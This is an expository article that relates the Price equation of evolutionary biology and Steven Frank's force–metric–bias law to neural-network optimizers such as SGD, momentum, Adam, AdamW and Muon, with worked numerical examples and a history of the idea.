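# Momentum, adaptive optimizers and regularization as terms of a selection equation

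## The Price equation and the updates used to train networks

The Price equation is an identity from evolutionary biology that splits the change in the average value of a trait in a population into two parts. The first arises because some types leave more descendants than others, and the second because descendants differ from their ancestors. George Price published the equation in the early 1970s, and biologists have used it since to reason about natural selection, but its algebra is not restricted to living things.

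Training a neural network is another process of repeated small changes. A network's behaviour depends on its parameters, a long list of numbers. The training program adjusts all of them, often hundreds of thousands of times, to reduce the network's errors. The rule for each adjustment is called an optimizer. Most optimizers in use combine a few standard components, such as a memory of earlier adjustments (momentum), a separate rescaling for each parameter, and a steady pull towards zero (weight decay).

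In *The Price Equation Reveals a Universal Force–Metric–Bias Law of Algorithmic Learning* (2025), the evolutionary biologist Steven Frank argued that optimizers and natural selection share a single form, Δθ = Mf + b + ξ. Judging that claim requires both sets of equations in full.

### Splitting the change in a mean

In a population with several types, type i makes up a fraction qᵢ and has trait value θᵢ, so the mean trait is θ̄ = Σqᵢθᵢ. A prime marks the next generation, but the primed quantities are still indexed by ancestor. The share of descendants whose ancestors were of type i, whatever their own traits, is q′ᵢ, and the average trait value of those descendants is θ′ᵢ. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, warns that the equation is very easy to derive but not easy to understand. The indexing by ancestor is a large part of the difficulty.

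By definition, the change in the mean is

Δθ̄ = Σq′ᵢθ′ᵢ − Σqᵢθᵢ

Subtract Σq′ᵢθᵢ from the first sum, add it back, and collect terms:

Δθ̄ = Σ(q′ᵢ − qᵢ)θᵢ + Σq′ᵢ(θ′ᵢ − θᵢ)

In the first sum the frequencies change while the trait values stay fixed. In the second the trait values change, at the new frequencies.

The usual statistical form needs one more definition. Let wᵢ = q′ᵢ/qᵢ, the factor by which type i's share of the population grows. This is relative fitness, and since the shares add up to one in both generations, its mean is exactly 1. The first sum is then Σqᵢ(wᵢ − 1)θᵢ, which is the covariance of fitness and trait. The second is Σqᵢwᵢ(θ′ᵢ − θᵢ), an average over the original population in which fitter types count for more. So

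Δθ̄ = Cov(w,θ) + E(wΔθ)

and this is the Price equation. (With raw offspring counts in place of relative fitness, the mean count multiplies the left-hand side.)

Biologists interpret the covariance as the part of the change due to selection. The other term covers all other causes, such as mutation, imperfect inheritance, a change in diet or, in Frank's 2012 review, lightning strikes. The derivation only rearranges a definition, so the equation is exact for any two collections with a mapping from one to the other. For the same reason, it can't be used to forecast change until someone supplies the fitnesses and offspring values.

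### A worked example

Suppose a trait takes the values 1, 2 and 3, and larger values are fitter.

| Trait value | Frequency | Fitness | Frequency after selection | Offspring value after a 10% shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 1.2 | 0.30 | 2.7 |

The covariance of fitness and trait is the average of wθ, which is 2.1, minus the product of their means, which is 2. Selection alone therefore moves the mean trait by 0.1, from 2 to 2.1, and the new frequencies in the fourth column give the same result.

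If every offspring's value is 10% smaller than its parent's, perhaps because food is short, the changes are −0.1, −0.2 and −0.3. The second term weights them by the frequencies after selection: 0.20 × (−0.1) + 0.50 × (−0.2) + 0.30 × (−0.3) = −0.21. The mean ends at 1.89, lower than it started, even though selection favoured large values.

E(wΔθ) is −0.21, although 10% of the original mean is only 0.20. The extra 0.01 arises because the fitter types have larger values, so they lose more in absolute terms, and they also leave more offspring. In symbols, E(wΔθ) = E(Δθ) + Cov(w,Δθ) = −0.20 − 0.01. Even the term meant to hold everything other than selection can therefore contain a correlation with fitness.

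### From a covariance to a matrix times a slope

A covariance is a variance times a regression slope. Fit a straight line to fitness as a function of the trait, by least squares:

wᵢ = 1 + f(θᵢ − θ̄) + ζᵢ

The slope is f = Cov(w,θ)/Var(θ), and the residual ζ is uncorrelated with the trait, so Cov(w,θ) = Var(θ) × f. In the example, the variance is 0.5 and fitness rises by 0.2 per unit of trait, so the covariance is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, as before.

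With several traits the same step gives

Δθ̄ = Mf

where M is now the covariance matrix of the traits and f lists the partial slopes: how fast fitness rises with each trait when the others stay fixed. Biologists know f as the selection gradient and the result as the Lande equation, after Russell Lande. It covers only the first Price term. Quantitative geneticists usually put the covariances of heritable values in the matrix, since only heritable differences reach the offspring. Frank uses the covariances of the traits themselves, which pushes any failure of inheritance into the second Price term.

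The matrix matters because traits vary together. Suppose body size and leg length each have variance 0.5, and their covariance is 0.3. Fitness rises by 0.2 per unit of size and, at a given size, does not depend on leg length. The Lande equation then gives a change of 0.1 in mean size and 0.06 in mean leg length, so legs get longer even though selection does not act on them directly. Conversely, a population with no variation in some direction cannot move that way, however steeply fitness rises in that direction.

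An equation for the mean does not show selection that changes the population but leaves its mean the same. If the fitnesses in the table were 1.2, 0.8 and 1.2, favoring both extremes, the mean fitness would still be 1, but the slope would be zero, so the mean trait value would not change. Selection would still change the frequencies from 0.25, 0.50 and 0.25 to 0.30, 0.40 and 0.30.

### Loss, gradient and the basic step

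In machine learning, θ stands for the parameters of one network. The loss L(θ) is a number that measures how badly the network does on its training data. For a language model, it is typically the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word fragment that actually came next. The gradient ∇L lists the slope of the loss for each parameter and points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Machine-learning papers minimise L, whereas Frank maximises a performance function U. The two conventions agree if U = −L.

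Gradient descent moves every parameter downhill in proportion to its slope:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L(θₜ)

The learning rate η sets the length of the step. Too small a value wastes computing time, and too large a value makes the parameters overshoot and diverge.

An exact gradient needs a pass through all the training data, which for a large model is out of the question. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes training the smaller of its two models on 32 trillion tokens (word fragments). Minibatch sampling makes each step affordable by estimating the gradient from a random sample of the data:

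gₜ = ∇L(θₜ) + ξₜ

Here ξₜ is sampling error with mean zero and variance inversely proportional to the sample size. Gradient descent with gₜ in place of the exact gradient is called stochastic gradient descent (SGD). For most of its training run, the DeepSeek model used batches of 75.5 million tokens per step, which is enormous by older standards but only about one part in 400,000 of the data.

### Momentum and Adam

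Momentum averages recent gradients, so that noise and back-and-forth movements partly cancel while a persistent direction survives:

mₜ = μmₜ₋₁ + (1 − μ)gₜ

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ηmₜ

Momentum averages the gradients, giving the current one weight 1 − μ and multiplying the weights of older ones by μ at each step. With μ = 0.95, a common setting, the newest gradient supplies 5% of the average and the latest thirteen or fourteen supply about half. Many programs leave out the factor 1 − μ. With μ = 0.95 and a steady gradient, the accumulated sum then grows to 20 times the average, and a smaller learning rate compensates.

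Momentum still uses one learning rate for every parameter. That is awkward when some parameters habitually have gradients thousands of times larger than others. The optimizer in Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, gives each parameter its own step size, based on how large its gradients have recently been. It keeps two running averages, one of the gradient and one of its square, and every operation applies to each parameter separately:

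mₜ = β₁mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁)gₜ

vₜ = β₂vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂)gₜ²

m̂ₜ = mₜ/(1 − β₁ᵗ) and v̂ₜ = vₜ/(1 − β₂ᵗ)

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ηm̂ₜ/(√v̂ₜ + ε)

Kingma and Ba's default settings are η = 0.001, β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 and ε = 10⁻⁸, where ε only prevents division by zero. If a parameter's gradient is steady, the ratio of m̂ to √v̂ is close to 1 or −1, and the parameter moves by about η per step regardless of the gradient's size. If the gradient keeps changing sign, m̂ is small next to √v̂ and the parameter hardly moves. Multiplying the loss by 1,000 changes the updates only through the tiny effect of ε.

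The third line is the start-up correction. Both averages start from zero, so at first they are too small, by different amounts. *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) illustrates this with a constant gradient g. After t steps the raw averages are (1 − β₁ᵗ)g and (1 − β₂ᵗ)g². At the default settings, the first step has m₁ = 0.1g and v₁ = 0.001g². Without a correction, the ratio m₁/√v₁ would make that step about 3.2 times too long. The error would grow to a factor of about 6.6 around the twelfth step and then fade slowly, because the average of squares needs on the order of a thousand steps to settle. Dividing the averages by 1 − β₁ᵗ and 1 − β₂ᵗ recovers g and g² exactly at every step. When the gradients are random draws from a fixed distribution, the correction is right on average, as Kingma and Ba show for the squares. They call the problem "initialization bias", using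 "bias" in the statistical sense, which is unrelated to the b in Frank's formula.

### Weight decay

Weight decay pulls every parameter towards zero by the same small fraction at each step, which keeps the parameters from growing without need:

θₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηλ)θₜ − ηgₜ

The coefficient λ sets the strength of weight decay. With the DeepSeek model's main settings of η = 0.00027 and λ = 0.1, each step removes 0.0027% of a weight. Under plain gradient descent, weight decay is equivalent to adding a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ‖² to the loss, because the gradient of that penalty is λθ. *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017) proved that this equivalence fails under Adam and introduced AdamW, a variant that applies the shrinkage outside Adam's rescaling.

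People first used weight decay to reduce overfitting, a network's tendency to memorise its training data. Apte (2026), in *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better*, argues that large models now train on so much data that they are unlikely to overfit, and that weight decay helps mainly by making training more stable and lowering the final loss.

### Two methods that use a full matrix

Newton's method uses curvature to take long steps where the slope changes slowly and short ones where it changes fast:

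θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − H⁻¹∇L(θₜ)

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. For a simple bowl, L = ½a(θ − c)², the gradient is a(θ − c) and the Hessian is a, so a single Newton step lands on the minimum c from any starting point. A gradient descent step with learning rate η multiplies the distance to c by 1 − ηa, which makes progress slow when curvature differs widely between directions. If one direction has curvature 100 and another has curvature 1, the learning rate must stay below 0.02 or the steep direction diverges, and then the flat direction closes less than 2% of its gap per step. Newton's method still reaches the minimum of such a bowl in one step. On a surface that curves downwards in places, it can head for a maximum or a saddle, so practical versions need safeguards.

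The natural gradient, which Shun'ichi Amari developed, measures the length of a step by how far the model's predictions move, so that the units of the parameters stop mattering:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ηF⁻¹∇L(θₜ)

F is the Fisher information matrix, the average of ∇log p (∇log p)ᵀ over the model's own outputs. It measures how strongly the output probabilities respond to small changes in the parameters. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. For a small step Δθ, the divergence between the old and new predictions is about ½ΔθᵀFΔθ. For a biased coin whose only parameter is the probability p of heads, F = 1/(p(1 − p)), which is 4 at p = 0.5 and about 101 at p = 0.99. The same slope therefore produces a step about 25 times shorter near certainty, where a small change in p produces a much larger divergence.

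### What large training runs use

Large training runs routinely use minibatch gradients, momentum and weight decay, but not the exact forms of Newton's method or the natural gradient. The larger DeepSeek-V4 model has 1.6 trillion parameters, so its Hessian would have about 2.6 × 10²⁴ entries and would still have to be inverted. Noise is a further problem, and Kingma and Ba had already set higher-order methods aside in 2014 as ill-suited to noisy objectives with very many parameters. Large runs instead use substitutes for the full matrix that need less computation.

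AdamW has been the default among these for years. *Navigating LLM Valley* (Ranganath, 2026), a survey from May, still calls it the dominant optimizer for large language models, both in pretraining (the long first phase on general text) and in later fine-tuning. But practice at the top end of pretraining has shifted towards Muon, an optimizer for matrix parameters, which make up most of a modern network. Apte dates the shift to 2025.

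Muon starts with the momentum average for a whole weight matrix. The singular value decomposition of this average is UΣVᵀ, where Σ holds the strength of each independent direction. Muon uses UVᵀ as the update, which gives every direction the same strength and prevents a few from dominating. Computing the decomposition exactly would be slow, so programs approximate UVᵀ with a few matrix multiplications.

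DeepSeek-V4 combines nearly everything above except the two full-matrix methods. Muon, with momentum 0.95 and weight decay 0.1, trains most of the network. AdamW, with β₂ at 0.95 and the same weight decay, trains the normalisation weights and the layers that turn tokens into vectors and back. The company's next report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), uses AdamW only for normalisation weights, biases and scaling factors. It also splits some attention weights into smaller blocks, one per head, before applying Muon, and cites GLM-5 and Kimi K3, two other Chinese models, as further evidence that this helps. All of this comes from companies that publish their training methods, and the makers of the strongest models mostly do not publish theirs.

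Muon's advantage over AdamW depends on how it is measured. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites a 2025 result that Muon trains multi-billion-parameter models with roughly twice AdamW's compute efficiency. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) compared the two from matched starting points on small language and vision models. Muon reached the lower test loss in all 20 pairs when both optimizers saw the same data. Measured by wall-clock time, AdamW was ahead on language, because the reference version of Muon spent more than half of the training time on the optimizer's own computation. The tests used small models on one accelerator, so the timing may be a poor guide to large distributed runs. It seems safest to treat both optimizers as current practice.

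### The likeness and the difference

Most of these rules have the same skeleton as the Lande equation, in which a matrix multiplies a slope.

| Rule | Matrix | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| Lande equation | Covariance matrix of the traits | Regression of fitness on the traits |
| Gradient descent | ηI (the same step size for every parameter) | −∇L |
| Newton's method | H⁻¹ | −∇L |
| Natural gradient | ηF⁻¹ | −∇L |
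| Adam | Diagonal, with entries η/(√v̂ + ε) | −m̂, an average of recent gradients |
| Muon | η(mmᵀ)^(−1/2) | −m, an average of recent gradients |

The last row rewrites UVᵀ as (mmᵀ)^(−1/2)m, and the two are equal whenever the inverse exists. Machine-learning researchers call a matrix in the position of (mmᵀ)^(−1/2) a preconditioner, and the DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash report describes Muon this way. Weight decay also has a biological counterpart. In the worked example, every offspring value shrank by 10% regardless of parent. Weight decay likewise shrinks every parameter by the same percentage, though a far smaller one, by multiplying it by 1 − ηλ.

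The symbols describe different things in the two equations. In the Lande equation, the slope is a regression across many individuals alive at the same time, and the matrix describes how those individuals vary. The population's history produces this matrix, and each generation changes it. In the worked example, selection reduces the variance from 0.50 to 0.49, and the shrinkage then reduces it to about 0.40. In an optimizer, an engineer chooses the matrix or the method for computing it, and can replace it during a run.

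A training run has only one parameter vector at a time, with no variants, frequencies or offspring. Applied literally, the Price equation treats it as a population of a single type with frequency 1 and fitness 1, so the covariance of fitness and trait is zero. Every step, including the gradient, therefore falls entirely into E(wΔθ), the term biologists use for all change not due to selection.

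## The case for one law of learning and selection

A single network has no population, and Frank gets round this by deriving a formula for populations that needs only a few summary quantities, and then allowing those quantities to come from something other than a population. The formula is

Δθ̄ = Mf + b + ξ, where b = Cβ + γ

and he calls it the force–metric–bias law, or FMB law. The force f is the slope of performance with respect to the parameters. The metric M is the matrix that multiplies the force and so sets how far each direction moves. The bias b covers deterministic change that does not come from the current force, and ξ is noise with mean zero.

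He describes the law as "not an empirical hypothesis but rather a universal mathematical structure". That means no observation of a population or a network could contradict it, so the case for it has to rest on what it explains and organises.

Frank also argues that the product Mf turns up in so many fields because learners share a problem, which is to improve performance as much as possible under a penalty on the distance moved. He narrowed this claim in revision. The preprint, first posted on 24 July 2025, has the sentence "Any learning algorithm faces the same fundamental challenge", but in the journal version of 31 October the sentence begins "Many learning algorithms". The word "universal" stayed in the title. The revision seems right, because a rule found by trial and error need not solve that trade-off, even though any update can be written in the form Mf + b + ξ.

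### From two regressions to a law

The force term comes straight from the Lande equation. Regressing fitness on the traits turns the covariance in the Price equation into Mf, where M is the covariance matrix of the traits. To connect f with a performance function U, Frank assumes that each type grows in proportion to its performance:

wᵢ = U(θᵢ)/ΣqⱼU(θⱼ)

(His first statement of this formula omits the frequencies qⱼ from the sum. The Bayesian version later in the paper includes them, and they are needed for mean fitness to equal 1.) If some constraint also affects which types grow, w still measures the actual growth, but f no longer depends only on the slope of U.

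For the bias term he repeats the regression with a different predictor. In place of the trait itself, he uses the change in the trait between parent and offspring:

wᵢ = constant + βΔθᵢ + ζᵢ

The second Price term is Cov(w,Δθ) + E(Δθ), and the covariance is again a variance times a slope, so

E(wΔθ) = Cβ + γ

where C is the covariance matrix of the changes and γ = E(Δθ) is the average change.

In the earlier example of 10% shrinkage, the changes have mean −0.2 and variance 0.005, and fitness falls by 2 per unit of Δθ. So γ = −0.20 and Cβ = 0.005 × (−2) = −0.01, which add up to the −0.21 found before. The slope is −2 because larger types are fitter and also lose more, not because shrinking makes an individual fitter.

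Neither regression produces the noise term ξ. Frank adds it "to complete the FMB law", a step that Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, identifies as the framework's most glaring gap. If w measures actual growth, including lucky births and accidental deaths, the two Price terms already account for the whole change, so ξ must be zero. For ξ to be nonzero, Mf and b must instead describe the expected change. The law then has the standard form of a stochastic differential equation for small steps, with Mf + b as the drift and ξ as the diffusion.

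The last step takes the formula from populations to points. As a population bunches up around its mean, a line fitted through its members approaches the tangent at the mean, and the regression slope becomes a gradient. Suppose performance is U = θ³ and the population consists of two equally common types, one on each side of θ = 1:

| Distance of each type from the mean | Variance, M | Regression slope, f | Shift in the mean, Mf |
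|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 2.92 | 0.029 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 2.999 | 0.0003 |

The slope converges to 3, the derivative of log U at θ = 1. The logarithm appears because relative fitness divides performance by its mean. Optimizers use the gradient of U itself, and their U is usually a negative loss, which cannot serve directly as a growth factor because growth factors are never negative. Taking fitness proportional to e^U solves both problems, since e^U is always positive and its logarithm is U.

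This step is less fragile than it looks. Grimmer adds that if the population has a Gaussian distribution, Lande's work shows that f is exactly the gradient of log mean fitness with respect to the population mean, whatever the variance. The population therefore climbs a blurred version of the fitness surface, and the blur shrinks as the variance does.

### Why the law does not need a population

The last column of the table is a problem for the argument because the variance that multiplies the slope vanishes as the slope becomes a gradient, and the population stops moving. A network does move during training, so its M cannot be a vanishing covariance. Frank writes that other aspects of geometric curvature replace the covariance in the limit, and he justifies this with a claim about sufficiency.

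Statistics are sufficient for a calculation if further detail about the data, here the frequencies, would not change the result. To calculate where the mean goes, we need only M, f, C, β, γ and the matrix D that shapes the noise (ξ = √D ε, where ε is a standard random vector).

The population in the earlier example had types at 1, 2 and 3, a variance of 0.5 and a fitness slope of 0.2, and selection moved its mean by 0.1. A lopsided population in which 80% of individuals have the value 1.65 and 20% have 3.41 also has a mean of 2 and a variance of 0.5, so the same fitness slope moves its mean by 0.1. A single network parameter at 2, with a learning rate of 0.5 and a performance slope of 0.2, also moves by 0.1. The 0.5 is the variance among individuals in the populations and a learning rate set by an engineer in the network, but it multiplies the slope in both cases. In Frank's words, "a covariance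 matrix is just a metric matrix".

The law extends from populations to single vectors because it applies to any system for which someone can supply the terms. That person is free to choose how to supply them.

The claim covers the mean after one step. Selection reduces the variance of the three-type population to 0.49 but raises that of the lopsided population to about 0.60, because the rare large type becomes more common. If the slope stays at 0.2, their means will next move by 0.098 and 0.119. So M and f are enough to reconstruct an update but not to find the next M. Biologists call a description dynamically sufficient if it contains everything needed to compute every later step, and Frank does not claim this for the FMB terms.

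His second way of relating single runs to populations is to treat a noisy run as a population spread out over time. When the gradient is weak relative to the noise, the parameters wander around a region instead of moving steadily in one direction. Over a long enough period, the places they visit form a distribution, much as the members of a population do at one moment. The equivalence requires the run to stay in one region long enough to sample it properly, so it fits a late, flat stretch of training better than the steep early descent.

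### The assignments

The table lists Frank's assignments for the main methods, in his convention of maximising U. The current gradient of U is gₜ, and mₜ and vₜ are the running averages of the gradient and its square. The momentum coefficient is u, and c is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A dash means he gives the method no such term.

| Method | Metric M | Force f | Bias b | Noise ξ |
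|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Covariance matrix of the traits | Regression of fitness on the traits | Cβ + γ | Chance in a finite population |
| Bayesian updating | Covariance of θ under the prior | Regression of relative likelihood on θ | – | – |
| Gradient descent | ηI | ∇U | – | – |
| Newton's method | (−H)⁻¹, with H the Hessian of U | ∇U | – | – |
| Minibatch sampling | ηI | ∇U | – | η × sampling error |
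| Langevin search | ηA, with A an estimate of inverse curvature | ∇U | – | √(2ηA) ε |
| Weight decay | ηI | ∇U | γ = −ηλθ, Cβ = 0 | – |
| Momentum | η(1−u)I | gₜ | γ = ηu·mₜ₋₁, Cβ = 0 | – |
| Adam | η/(√vₜ + c), on the diagonal | gₜ | C = M, β = u·mₜ₋₁/(1−u), γ = 0 | – |

He treats zero as each parameter's prior value under weight decay. A parameter returns to zero unless its effect on performance keeps it away, so parameters that hardly affect performance end up near zero. Because the pull depends only on the parameter's current value, it goes in γ.

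The momentum entry follows from splitting the running average into the contribution of the current gradient, η(1−u)gₜ, and that of past gradients, ηu·mₜ₋₁. The first is force and the second is bias. Adam also uses past gradients this way, but Frank assigns their contribution to Cβ, the part of the bias associated with performance, and sets γ to zero. The algorithms don't require this different treatment, since moving the contribution into γ would leave every Adam update unchanged.

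Minibatch sampling introduces noise because it estimates the gradient from part of the data. Langevin search adds noise on purpose, combining a gradient step and a random step in every update. Its random steps have covariance 2ηA, so they are largest in the directions where the surface bends least. Frank argues that a random jump is most likely to reach a better slope in these directions. For the last three rows, he drops the noise by assuming very large batches. With small batches, Adam would be harder to fit into the equation because vₜ includes the square of the current noisy gradient. The same sampling error would then affect both the metric and the force, so it would not separate neatly into an added term with mean zero.

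Mirror descent is one of the methods in the paper that test the scheme harder than gradient descent does. It transforms the parameters, takes a gradient step in the transformed space and maps the result back, which does not look like a matrix times a slope. With a logarithmic transformation, the rule is θ′ = θe^(ηg). Frank shows that for small steps such rules reduce to Mf, with M = ηθ in this case. Starting from θ = 0.5 with ηg = 0.1, the exact rule gives 0.5526 and the reduced one gives 0.55. The reduced rule is a close approximation here, whereas the Price equation is exact.

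The Kalman filter, which engineers use to track a moving object from imprecise measurements, fits the law exactly. Suppose the current estimate of a position is 10, with variance 4, and a new measurement with error variance 2 gives 13. The gap between measurement and prediction is 3, and its variance is 4 + 2 = 6. Frank's force is 3/6 = 0.5 and his metric is 4, so the estimate moves by 4 × 0.5 = 2, to 12, which matches the standard answer. The metric here is a genuine covariance that describes the spread of beliefs about the object's position, and those beliefs correspond to the population.

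### One step of Adam

Suppose a parameter late in a training run has a current performance gradient of 2 and a previous running average mₜ₋₁ of 1, with u = 0.9 and √vₜ = 2. We set η in Frank's version to 0.01 and ignore the tiny constant c.

The metric is 0.01/2 = 0.005, so the force contributes 0.005 × 2 = 0.010. The slope β is 0.9 × 1/0.1 = 9, so the bias contributes 0.005 × 9 = 0.045. The parameter moves by the sum, 0.055.

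The usual form of Adam gives the same answer. The new running average is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.1. Dividing by √vₜ gives 0.55, and multiplying by an ordinary learning rate of 0.1 gives 0.055. Frank's η has to be smaller by a factor of 1−u because his algebra ends with Δθ = Mmₜ/(1−u).

Decoupled weight decay, as in AdamW, uses the ordinary learning rate, here 0.1. With λ = 0.01 and a current parameter value of 3, it also subtracts 0.1 × 0.01 × 3 = 0.003 from the parameter.

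| Part of the step | Calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Force, Mf | 0.005 × 2 | +0.010 |
| Momentum, Cβ | 0.005 × 9 | +0.045 |
| Weight decay, γ | −0.1 × 0.01 × 3 | −0.003 |
| Total | | +0.052 |

The split shows which terms the metric multiplies. If the same decay had been added to the loss as a penalty, it would have become part of the gradient, and Adam would have divided it by √vₜ. Once the running average had adjusted, the pull would have been about 0.0015, half its actual strength.

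More than four-fifths of the movement before decay counts as bias. If the gradient held steady, that share would settle at u, which is 90% here and 95% at the other common setting, even though all the movement would come from the same slope. "Bias" in this scheme therefore means any contribution that did not come from the gradient at this step, even if it points uphill.

Frank's mapping leaves out Adam's start-up correction, which divides both running averages by factors that make up for starting at zero. Kingma and Ba point out that a program can instead leave the averages uncorrected and multiply the learning rate by √(1−β₂ᵗ)/(1−β₁ᵗ). At the default settings, this factor is 0.32 on the first step and approaches 1 over a few thousand steps. Multiplying Frank's η by this factor, in both M and C, restores the full algorithm apart from a negligible change in the constant c.

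### Three ways to read the equation

A process of change has a starting state, a rule and an end state, and any two of them determine the third. Frank distinguishes three readings of the Price equation according to which part is unknown.

In the descriptive reading, the states before and after the change are both given, and the rule follows from them by definition. For example, three types might have frequencies of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.25 in one census, and their descendants 0.20, 0.50 and 0.30 in the next. Dividing the new frequencies by the old gives fitnesses of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2, which are exact but contain no information about causes.

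The inductive reading uses the same two censuses but treats the fitnesses as evidence about hidden forces. A biologist might regress fitness on the trait, find a slope of 0.2, and conclude that something in the environment favours larger trait values. Frank thinks natural selection works this way too, because selection leaves a population with more of what succeeded, and so with information about its surroundings. The inference is only as reliable as our knowledge of the other forces at work, such as environmental change or mutation biased in one direction.

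Optimizers belong to the deductive reading, in which the state and the rule are given and the program computes the next state. M can be chosen only in this case, because an engineer can pick a matrix that responds to a slope in any direction, while a population is limited to the variation it has.

Frank uses the three readings to account for Fisher information, which appears in statistics, population genetics and machine learning alike. For a change in frequencies, the related quantity is the squared Fisher–Rao length

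F = Σ(Δqᵢ)²/qᵢ

which is 0.05²/0.25 + 0 + 0.05²/0.25 = 0.02 in the census example. Descriptively, F equals the variance in fitness by definition. Inductively, it is the rise in mean fitness that selection has produced. Deductively, it serves as a measure of distance, and an engineer looks for the step that gains the most performance for a given length.

Frank also equates F with fᵀMf, which is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.02 here, but the two are equal only when the traits account for all the variation in fitness. In the earlier example where selection favoured both extremes, F is 0.04 and fᵀMf is zero. A single parameter vector has no frequencies, so computing a Fisher matrix for it requires what Frank calls "an arbitrary assumption" about how much weight to give the alternatives.

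### What the common form explains

The benefit Frank stresses most is that one law explains why the same expressions keep appearing in separate fields. Bayesian updating is the clearest example. If the three types are rival hypotheses with prior probabilities 0.25, 0.50 and 0.25, and the relative likelihoods of some new data are 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2, Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by its likelihood and gives 0.20, 0.50 and 0.30. These numbers match those from the census because the two calculations are the same.

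Selection is also directly related to information theory. If we replace fitness with its logarithm, the gain from selection becomes ΣΔqᵢ log wᵢ, which is the sum of the Kullback–Leibler divergences from old to new frequencies and from new to old. In the example this sum is 0.0203, close to F = 0.02, and the two values converge as the changes get smaller.

The second Price term also has a counterpart in variational Bayes, a method for approximating a posterior that is too hard to compute. The method maximises a score that rises with fit to the data and falls with distance from the prior. Frank chooses the "trait" so that its mean is this score. The first Price term is then the improved fit, +0.0203 in the example, and the second is the penalty for distance from the prior, −0.0101. Here the second term arises because moving the probabilities changes the standard against which the score measures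 them, and it has nothing to do with inheritance or momentum. Frank is referring to this kind of change when he says that bias includes changes in the "frame of reference".

His explanation of Mf itself rests on the trade-off between gain and distance. To first order, a step Δθ improves performance by f·Δθ. Suppose it also has a cost of ½ΔθᵀM⁻¹Δθ, which grows with the square of the distance. Gain minus cost is greatest where its derivative is zero:

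f − M⁻¹Δθ = 0, so Δθ = Mf

Using ordinary distance then gives gradient descent, and using the divergence between old and new predictions gives the natural gradient. Frank also argues that inverse curvature is often a good choice of M. Selection fits the same pattern, though nobody designed it. Of all frequency changes with the same Fisher–Rao length, the one that selection makes raises mean fitness the most. In the census example, that increase is 0.02. Shifting 5.8% of the population from the middle type to the top type has the same length but would raise mean fitness by only about 0.012.

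This seems to be the strongest part of the case. The law's algebra merely permits a matrix and a slope to appear together, but the trade-off gives a reason to expect them together whenever a process makes the most of a small step. The argument applies only to the Mf part and does not explain the form of momentum and weight decay, which enter as additions.

A single law also gives a common basis for comparing algorithms. Frank arranges them by where they get their information. Newton's method uses only the current point, while evolution strategies, which try many variants at each step, use a whole population. The natural gradient takes its slope from one point and its metric from a distribution. Adam uses information from its earlier steps in place of a population.

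Adam and the Kalman filter both build up their metrics over time, but Adam averages squared gradients, while the Kalman filter uses an explicit model of how the tracked object moves. Natural selection tends to use up variation in the directions where it acts most strongly, which slows later progress until mutation restores that variation. CMA-ES, a widely used evolution strategy, by contrast has a rule for maintaining enough variation to keep searching.

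Frank also expects the law to help in designing new algorithms, but his paper contains no new optimizer and no experiment, only suggestions. He suggests that methods for estimating curvature "may illuminate evolutionary dynamics", that the similarity between Kalman filters and common optimizers may lead to refinements, and that standard methods might gain from a version of the law with learning at two levels. Grimmer, who calls the law "a genuine and powerful unification", later derived optimizers from evolutionary assumptions, but had to add a model of mutation and inheritance that the law does not contain.

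### From the 2012 review to the chain rule

The law came late in a long research programme. Frank opened his 2012 review of the Price equation with an epigraph on how mathematics presents the "same" object in different ways. For example, 1729 and 1 + 12³ are the same number, but each form suggests a different way of computing it. The papers that followed apply this idea to equations of change, rearranging them to show connections without changing their content.

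The distinction between force and bias goes back to Ronald Fisher, a founder of population genetics, who separated the direct effect of natural selection from the effect of a changing environment. Frank (2015), in *D'Alembert's direct and inertial forces acting on populations*, recast Fisher's division in terms of mechanics, as a direct force and an opposing inertial force. The two balance in relative fitness, whose mean is always 1, so any gain from the spread of fitter types disappears when fitness is recalculated relative to the new average. Frank (2017), in *Universal expressions of population change by the Price equation*, put the division in nearly its later form, with one part of the equation describing forces that change probabilities while the members' values stay fixed, and the other describing changes in those values. Frank (2018), in *The Price Equation Program*, extended the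 comparison to thermodynamics, Bayesian inference and physical mechanics. The 2025 paper mainly adds the optimizers, along with separate terms for the metric and the noise.

The latest instalment goes back to something more elementary. Frank (2026), in *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, traces the whole family of decompositions to the rule for the change in a product:

Δ(bx) = bΔx + x′Δb

The first part changes x while b keeps its old value, and the second changes b with x at its new value. Replacing b with a list of trait values and x with a list of their frequencies, then adding up the products, gives the Price equation.

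The same rule gives Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection. Regressing fitness on genes expresses mean fitness as the sum of each gene's average effect times its frequency. The change in mean fitness then has two parts, one due to changes in frequencies and one due to changes in average effects. Fisher's theorem concerns only the first, which equals the additive genetic variance in fitness. Frank notes that in 1941 Fisher insisted he had never written about the evolution of mean fitness, and wondered why the geneticist Sewall Wright kept linking the theorem to it.

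Economists independently arrived at the same arithmetic in the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition of wage gaps. Suppose group A averages 12 years of education and earns $2,000 for each year, while group B averages 14 years and earns $1,500 for each. Group B's mean income is then $21,000, which is $3,000 less than group A's $24,000. Its extra education adds $4,000, and its lower return on education subtracts $7,000. A biologist following Fisher would concentrate on the first figure, while an economist studying discrimination would care more about the second, because unequal treatment may be one cause of the lower return.

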